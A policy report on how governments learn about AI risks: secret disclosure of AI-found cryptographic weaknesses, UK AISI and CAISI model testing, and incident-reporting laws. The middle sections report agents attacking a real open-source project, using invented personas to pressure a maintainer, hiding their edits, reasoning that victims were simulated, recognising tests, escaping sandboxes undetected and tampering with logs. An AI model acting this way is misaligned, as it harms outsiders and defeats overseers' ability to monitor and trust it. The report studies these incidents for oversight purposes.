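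A mathematical weakness affects every correct implementation of the algorithm. Browser makers, banks, phone companies and makers of industrial equipment all have to change their products, and two machines can use a new algorithm only if both support it. There is no practical way to warn all these organisations privately.

The normal 90-day deadline does not fit either. In June Trump signed a separate order on post-quantum cryptography, which gives agencies until 2035 to finish changing over. Their most important systems must switch to the new methods of key exchange by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031. Nearly everyone would still be exposed if the companies published after 90 days, but waiting for the last agency would mean keeping the secret for about nine years.

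The companies probably could not keep knowledge of the weaknesses to themselves. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others can, and the joint statement points out that American labs are not the only ones. Someone could also steal the work, and VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies remain vulnerable to state hackers. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

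The NSA also could not give operators useful advice, such as which algorithms to remove first, without hinting at which were weak. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied the guidance and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA, the other common family, might be adequate for now. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his analysis. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected.

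Within two days, any attacker who followed the subject had a plausible list of targets. By then, keeping the algorithm's name secret helped much less than keeping the method secret. Withholding the name also did some harm, because a hospital's technology manager could not tell from three conflicting hints whether to replace RSA that year or later.

### An earlier proposal for reporting abilities

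*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) had proposed extending disclosure from flaws to AI models' dual-use abilities, meaning those useful for both attack and defence. Under this plan, a company or outside tester who discovered such an ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious it was and pass the report to agencies and companies able to prepare a defence.

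This fits the December case better than ordinary disclosure does. If VandeHei is right, the companies first warned officials about an ability, their models' general progress in mathematics. Fixing one weakness also doesn't remove that ability, since a model that has found one may find another in the replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

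But the 2024 plan depends on a coordinator that defenders trust to pass on reports. The NSA has many mathematicians, so it was well placed to judge the findings. It also breaks other countries' codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret.

### The clearinghouse and the 2015 law

The June executive order on frontier AI had created a different channel, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, but VandeHei's account of the cryptography talks doesn't mention it. The clearinghouse would have had no patch to distribute, though it could still help decide which banks and utilities should change their systems first and find out which old machines can't be upgraded.

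Companies that report flaws also worry about lawsuits and regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which leaves sharing voluntary, was meant to reassure them. It protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, lets competitors exchange that information without breaking antitrust law, and exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests. It also bars agencies from using what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities. That protection has mattered more to AI companies since the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models in June.

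Congress wrote the law with hacking in mind, but its definition of a security vulnerability is broad enough that a weak algorithm probably qualifies. The companies' choice of recipient may be a bigger problem. The law generally protects a company from lawsuits over reports to the government only if it uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, and these companies reportedly went to the NSA and the Commerce Department.

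The law is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Anything companies shared under it before that date stays protected, which should cover reports from the summer. A report made in December has the same protection only if Congress extended the law again.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also agreed in 2025 to exchange information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that eight companies, including those three, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster change to new standards in a joint statement on 2 December. At least one of the eight, Cloudflare, knew more than it could publish. Prince wrote that the company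 had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal".

### A reported request to stop

According to VandeHei, the Trump administration also asked the companies to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI kept testing after officials asked them to stop expanding it. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

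A pause would reduce the number of dangerous findings that somebody could steal, but it would also leave defenders with less warning if a foreign laboratory continued its research. The joint statement takes the second view, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

If officials did make the request, they also gave companies a reason to stay quiet about their findings, since a company that reports one early may have to stop the work that produced it. VandeHei wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which would give companies another reason to hesitate.

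### Which governments knew

Britain's is the only other government publicly known to have received the secret finding. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The British government therefore depended on the US government for a warning about systems that British banks and hospitals use.

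Other countries had less information. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, issued its own call for stronger encryption on 3 December, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). It could have done so on the basis of the NSA's notice alone. European cybersecurity officials fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their own systems are secure, according to Clark and Roussi's *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (2026).

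Telling more governments adds people who could leak the secret, and some governments would rather use the weakness than repair it. But the same algorithms protect German and American banks. Someone who finds a weakness ordinarily reports it to those who can fix it. In this case, the companies seem to have chosen recipients based on existing intelligence partnerships.

### The markets

Investors had to guess how serious the problem was. Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Bitcoin was an obvious thing to sell because its owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves. On 3 December, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 coins to newer, more secure types of address.

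The joint statement left open whether elliptic curves were affected. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), an article on the little-known site The Rupture Brief, reported that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on 5 December and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

It is hard to keep a finding secret fairly when it affects prices this much. Company staff, officials and outside experts may have known about it for months, and any of them could have sold before the public found out. The bank chiefs whom the Treasury warned privately in April had gained much less of an advantage, because anyone could read about that risk the same day.

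### Conditions for keeping the secret

The case for secrecy is stronger here than in any of the earlier briefings because the algorithms are in use, nobody can replace them quickly, and ordinary users could do nothing with the details of an attack. Anthropic does publish some findings of this kind. In July it published attacks that Mythos Preview had found on two algorithms, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explained that the attacks did not affect any production systems. It also published the lattice papers, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government.

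A secret like this still needs independent confirmation, because people are spending a lot of money because of it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders can check an attack found by AI. If the attack runs in a few hours, the finder can share the code so others can test whether it recovers keys. If the attack only shortens a very long calculation, outsiders may need a computer-checked proof, and human experts must still confirm that the theorem means what the finder claims.

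Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is "new" and "valid" is the best outside confirmation so far, though it is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves. It is also reassuring that two companies found weaknesses separately, but only if they found the same one, which is unclear from their statement. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. A few respected academics could be allowed to publish a single paragraph confirming that they have checked the result and saying roughly how serious it is.

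The plan for a repair is much further along. NIST had already published post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of internet traffic in Britain, and the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

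Soghoian worries that panic will make the change needlessly expensive and cause outages, as organisations replace encryption without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000. More detail would help them decide what can wait. In its only statement that week, a short one, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms but did not name any that the discoveries affect.

Neither the companies nor the government has given a date or condition for publishing the details. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it finds itself, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

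Tying disclosure to a condition would be less risky than setting a fixed date, because nobody knows how long it will take to replace the algorithms. The companies could promise to name the algorithms once the main browsers, cloud services and payment networks have stopped relying on them, and to publish the methods later. They could also agree to publish sooner if someone else finds the same weakness. In the meantime, they could post hashes of their findings, as Anthropic did in April for unpatched software flaws, so that people can eventually check what the companies knew in December.

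## Government testing in Britain and the United States

Governments can check many claims about AI models by running the models themselves, whereas outsiders could not check the December findings on cryptography. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test frontier models this way, often before release. In July 2026 one of the British tests went wrong, and an agent attacked a real software project. The institute learned things about the model that a briefing would probably not have revealed, but it also put people at risk without their consent.

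### From the access agreement to the report

An evaluation starts with an agreement on access. In August 2024 the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let it examine the companies' major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements. The announcement included no minimum testing time or right to publish results. Both companies also signed voluntary memoranda with the British government in 2025.

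The June 2026 executive order added a 30-day limit on early access to covered models, and Anthropic made further promises to the US government that month. Because the review framework is secret, outsiders don't know what else companies have accepted.

The company then supplies either the version of the model that customers will get or a snapshot, which is a copy saved while development continues. In one set of tests, UK AISI looked for signs of misalignment in a snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from before its release, and in two earlier models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The institute considers misalignment significantly harder to measure than ability. Testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it could.

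Testers can run the model with its safeguards on to learn what an ordinary customer could get it to do, or with them off to learn its full ability. Its full ability matters if a criminal finds a jailbreak or steals the model. Anthropic describes running without safeguards as standard for cyber evaluations. An official who reads a result needs to know which setting produced it.

A typical cyber test takes place on a cyber range, a simulated network where testers have hidden a piece of data. An agent tries to reach the data by itself over many steps. Testers repeat the exercise because the same model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

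Afterwards the testers report to the company, which can fix weaknesses before release if there is time. The public may learn much less. In December 2026 UK AISI published results for its newest test model under the code name DERWENT without disclosing who had made it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Readers could follow the trend across models from the results, but could not tell which company's product to be careful with.

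### The two test centres

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About eight times CAISSI's | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, but refusal is risky |
| Published test reports in late 2026 | Yes | No |

The budget figures come from an Associated Press article that ABC News carried. The article also reports that the administration hired a director for the American centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because a well-staffed centre could finish its reviews sooner.

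One advantage CAISI has over UK AISI is that its parent department can stop a model, as Anthropic learned in June. UK AISI depends much more on the goodwill of American companies, but its handling of the July incident suggests that it is willing to embarrass them.

### What happened in July

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute made 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

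In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

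The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

UK AISI had given these agents the internet connection on purpose, so unlike OpenAI's agents earlier that month, they had not escaped. Nobody had told them not to deceive real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. These mistakes probably encouraged the behaviour but do not fully explain it, since agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

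The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but they had no live monitoring of the test itself that could have caught the agent sooner.

OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so UK AISI had a few days' warning that agents in a cyber test might attack outsiders. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough.

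UK AISI also stressed that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners without the classifiers built into Fable 5. Those partners may have been using a version closer to the one tested than the institute's statement suggests, though Anthropic chooses them and they use the model for defence.

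### The replay experiments

The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments based on the record of the original run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue from there. A simulator without internet access generated realistic results for each action, so nothing reached the outside world.

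Their edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer. With about four edits on average, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

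Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they told the researchers, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception.

Mythos 5 also gave more bad reasons than the other models for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

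To see whether the July run was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, they gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it, then counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
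| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked impractical, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret because it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might behave differently on a real network.

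### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic and UK AISI published separate studies on 23 October. Anthropic's study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

The company's public position had become more self-critical since the summer. In August it called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That statement emphasized the test. By October the company was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

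The two organisations worked closely together. A few researchers on each side could read the complete records, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. UK AISI was also sharing the records with METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed OpenAI's July incident, for an independent review.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that British and American testers both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on why newer models behaved better. Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or those models may have realised more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often.

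### What a presentation would have missed

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June but did not review its own tests for behaviour like the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI disclosed that attack in late July. Executives who briefed officials in June could hardly have described a problem their company had not looked for, so they could have answered every question honestly and still left officials with the wrong idea.

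A live demonstration might not have helped either, even if officials had typed their own questions, because Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked it about attacking the maintainer and gave it enough evidence. To learn what it did during a long and difficult task, officials had to set one and read the records. UK AISI could also read the models' full chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it works through a problem, so it could see how Mythos 5 had justified the attack.

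Unlike a presentation, an AI agent being tested can send malicious code to a stranger. UK AISI had to notify GitHub, which hosted the project, and contact other people its agents had affected. By August it had also scanned around 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, iTnews reported.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the two-month pause, and it is unclear how much the pause limited British testing of that model.

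### The limits of testing

UK AISI took almost three months from the first alert to reach its October findings. The 30 days in the June order may be enough to notice such an incident but probably not to explain it. Testers therefore also need access after release, which the 2024 agreements provided for.

Short tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run in a hundred on average, testers who do 50 runs have about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

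Developers may also train a model further or add a filter between testing and launch, so a published result may not describe the product that customers use. UK AISI's December results for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for example, come from a pre-release version with the safeguards off. Testers can partly solve this problem by repeating the most important tests on the final version.

A harder problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass the test and then misbehave in use. The 96% figure measures how often Mythos 5.2 suspected a test, so it does not show whether the suspicion changed how the model behaved.

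Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal activity. It found that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a result discussed in cheema's (2026) LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%, which is lower than UK AISI's percentage but arguably more worrying because it concerns choices and not just thoughts. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, officials can't tell how far to discount a good result.

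Test results that show misbehaviour are easier to use than those that show good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated.

Testers also need to follow what a model is doing, and this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. 凤凰网 reported that GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit for problems solved this way was about six minutes. A tester reading the model's notes would see none of that reasoning.

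In another of these tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do. An automated monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

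### The dispute over CAISSI's independence

In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

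On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that people at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials. Critics worried that this would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

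The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI or say whether its findings would remain independent. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a test result, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

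The coordination problem seems real. In June the Commerce Department shut down two models whose safeguards its own test centre admired, according to Anthropic. Closer contact with the White House might prevent a repeat. But White House officials also negotiate release terms with companies. If the testers report to them, officials who have promised a company a quick release may not welcome a bad test result.

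UK AISI is not independent of its government either, because it belongs to a ministry. But it routinely publishes its findings, which gives outsiders some protection, since a minister who wanted to suppress a finding would have to stop a report that people expect. CAISI could offer similar protection by publishing a summary soon after each model's release, without the details that would help an attacker.

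### Using briefings and tests together

A company briefing can make a short test much more useful. Developers can tell testers which behaviour worried them, what went wrong in internal use and how the new version differs from the last. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favouring task completion contributed to the July attack, but they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to be confident. Anthropic's engineers could explain the training to them in a closed session without revealing it to competitors.

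Tests also help officials ask better questions in briefings. An official who knew that Mythos 5 could justify an attack by claiming that the victim was simulated might ask whether Anthropic's automated monitors would catch this. In a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that one of its monitors probably would not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Asking only whether the company monitors its agents would probably have produced a more reassuring answer.

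Agencies that can't test a model themselves, as CISA couldn't in April, would benefit from hearing from the testers and the company in the same session. The company could explain how it expects customers to use the model, and the testers could say which of the company's claims they had checked and where their results differed.

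## Laws that require confidential reports: California, New York and the European Union

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to report certain risks and accidents, and companies that fail to do so can be fined. Officials keep most of these reports private, so the public may learn no more from them than from a closed-door briefing. In Britain and at the federal level in the United States, companies still choose whether to brief officials or give them access to a model.

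### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, over fears that it would hurt the state's AI industry.

The law applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue counts as a "large" developer and must also publish, and follow, a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack by a model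 without meaningful human oversight.

In California, confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The report need only state the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack.

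Large developers also send the office a summary of "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summary covers only assessments the developer has done, so a company that does few will have little to report.

California's public-records law does not cover either kind of report, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. The public gets an annual report that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027, so nobody outside the government yet knows how many incidents companies reported in the law's first year. If there were only one or two, readers may still be able to guess which company was involved.

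The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, and far less for OpenAI or Google. A company is more likely to worry about the publicity than about the fine.

### What the law missed in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California decided that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

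The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only on the scale described above. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

An incident can also qualify without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The July attack might have met this condition. Chris Painter of METR told senators that the agents had tried to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs, but that testimony came three weeks after Pho's article. The company judges first whether a deception "materially" increased the risk, and if it decides the deception did not, the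 state may never learn of the incident.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original. In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislature's deadline for passing bills that year was about a week away.

The public parts of the law were easier for outsiders to enforce. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released GPT-6 Astra. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is not a legal finding. The group could make it only because OpenAI's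 commitment was public, whereas outsiders have no way to notice that a company skipped a confidential summary.

California also used older legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. The state can use a subpoena to investigate an incident thoroughly even if SB 53 never required a report, but it must first learn that the incident happened.

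*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies check their claims. So far, California relies more on trust than on checking. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to test models, and the same report acknowledges that the state needs better means of evaluation and more information about serious incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

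New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final text on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law, including some of its main definitions, closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An incident like the one in July would therefore probably fall outside this law too.

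New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, about a fifth of the time California allows. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The required contents of a New York report, as listed by the insurance research company IRMI, are the same as California's. Three days is enough time to fill in the form but probably not to find out why a model misbehaved, so the first report may well contain mistakes.

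New York's choice of regulator may matter more than its deadline. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. The department already requires financial firms to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, so it has experience with such notices. The new office can also write rules, which could define unclear phrases such as "loss of control." Large developers must register with the department and pay a share of its costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. This gives the office income that doesn't depend on yearly budget negotiations.

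New York's fines for repeat offenders are higher than California's. Under the terms announced in December 2025, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

New York dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's SB 53 does protect some employees who report dangers. This protection is especially useful when a company's reports are secret, because its staff may be the only people who know that a report is false or missing.

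### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can therefore learn of a model while it is still in training.

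A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance in some other way.

A company that follows the code sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it launches a model in Europe. The report describes the model and what it can do, the risks the company looked for, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and any findings from outside evaluators. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It can't black out passages unless a national security law requires it, and it must update the report if its reasoning no longer holds. The public may get only a summary.

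A company's written argument gives officials a much better record than a briefing does. If a model later causes harm, they can go back to the argument and find the assumption that was wrong, which would be hard to do with notes from a meeting.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code turns this into deadlines:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
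- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Companies then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. They have to analyse the cause, which neither California nor New York requires in its basic report.

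Officials who handle this material must protect trade secrets and security information. The Commission can go beyond what companies send by demanding documents, appointing independent experts and testing a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million.

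These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties first applied to new models. The Commission therefore could not compel Anthropic to provide documents or access when the company restricted Mythos Preview in April. Euro area banks were still waiting for the model in July.

The new powers might not have helped the banks anyway. They let the AI Office and its experts examine a model, but they don't entitle a bank to use the model on its own code. They also apply to models on the European market, so a company that keeps a model out of Europe can argue that the Act does not cover it. A release to a few partners could lead to a dispute over whether the model is on the market. It is unclear whether the Commission has tested any version of Mythos.

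### One incident under three laws

Suppose in March 2027 an American company with $2 billion in revenue tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An agent running on the model escapes the test environment, breaks into a shipping firm in Rotterdam and copies its customer records. The firm spends $3 million on repairs, and nobody is hurt. The company's staff discover the attack on a Monday morning.

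In California the company probably doesn't have to report anything, for the same reasons as in July. If the agent also falsified its logs to hide from the company's monitoring, the rule on deception might apply, and the company would then have until the Tuesday two weeks later to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The company might also mention the attack in its next quarterly summary, but only if it had assessed what the attack meant for catastrophic risk.

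The result would likely be the same under New York law, except that any report would be due on Thursday morning. The law covers models developed or operated in New York, so a company that tested the model only in another state might argue that it had no duty to report.

The victim is European, but the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The company therefore probably does not have to tell the AI Office. If it was already selling the model in Europe, the code's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks would probably apply, and the report would be due on Saturday.

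The result changes a good deal if the agent hits a hospital instead and a patient dies.

| | Unreleased model, nobody hurt | Model already on sale, a patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report, unless the agent deceived the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger |
| New York | The same exception | 72 hours, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger |
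| European Union | Probably no report | 10 days, or two if the hospital's systems suffer serious and irreversible disruption |

All these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report later, as OpenAI could have in July.

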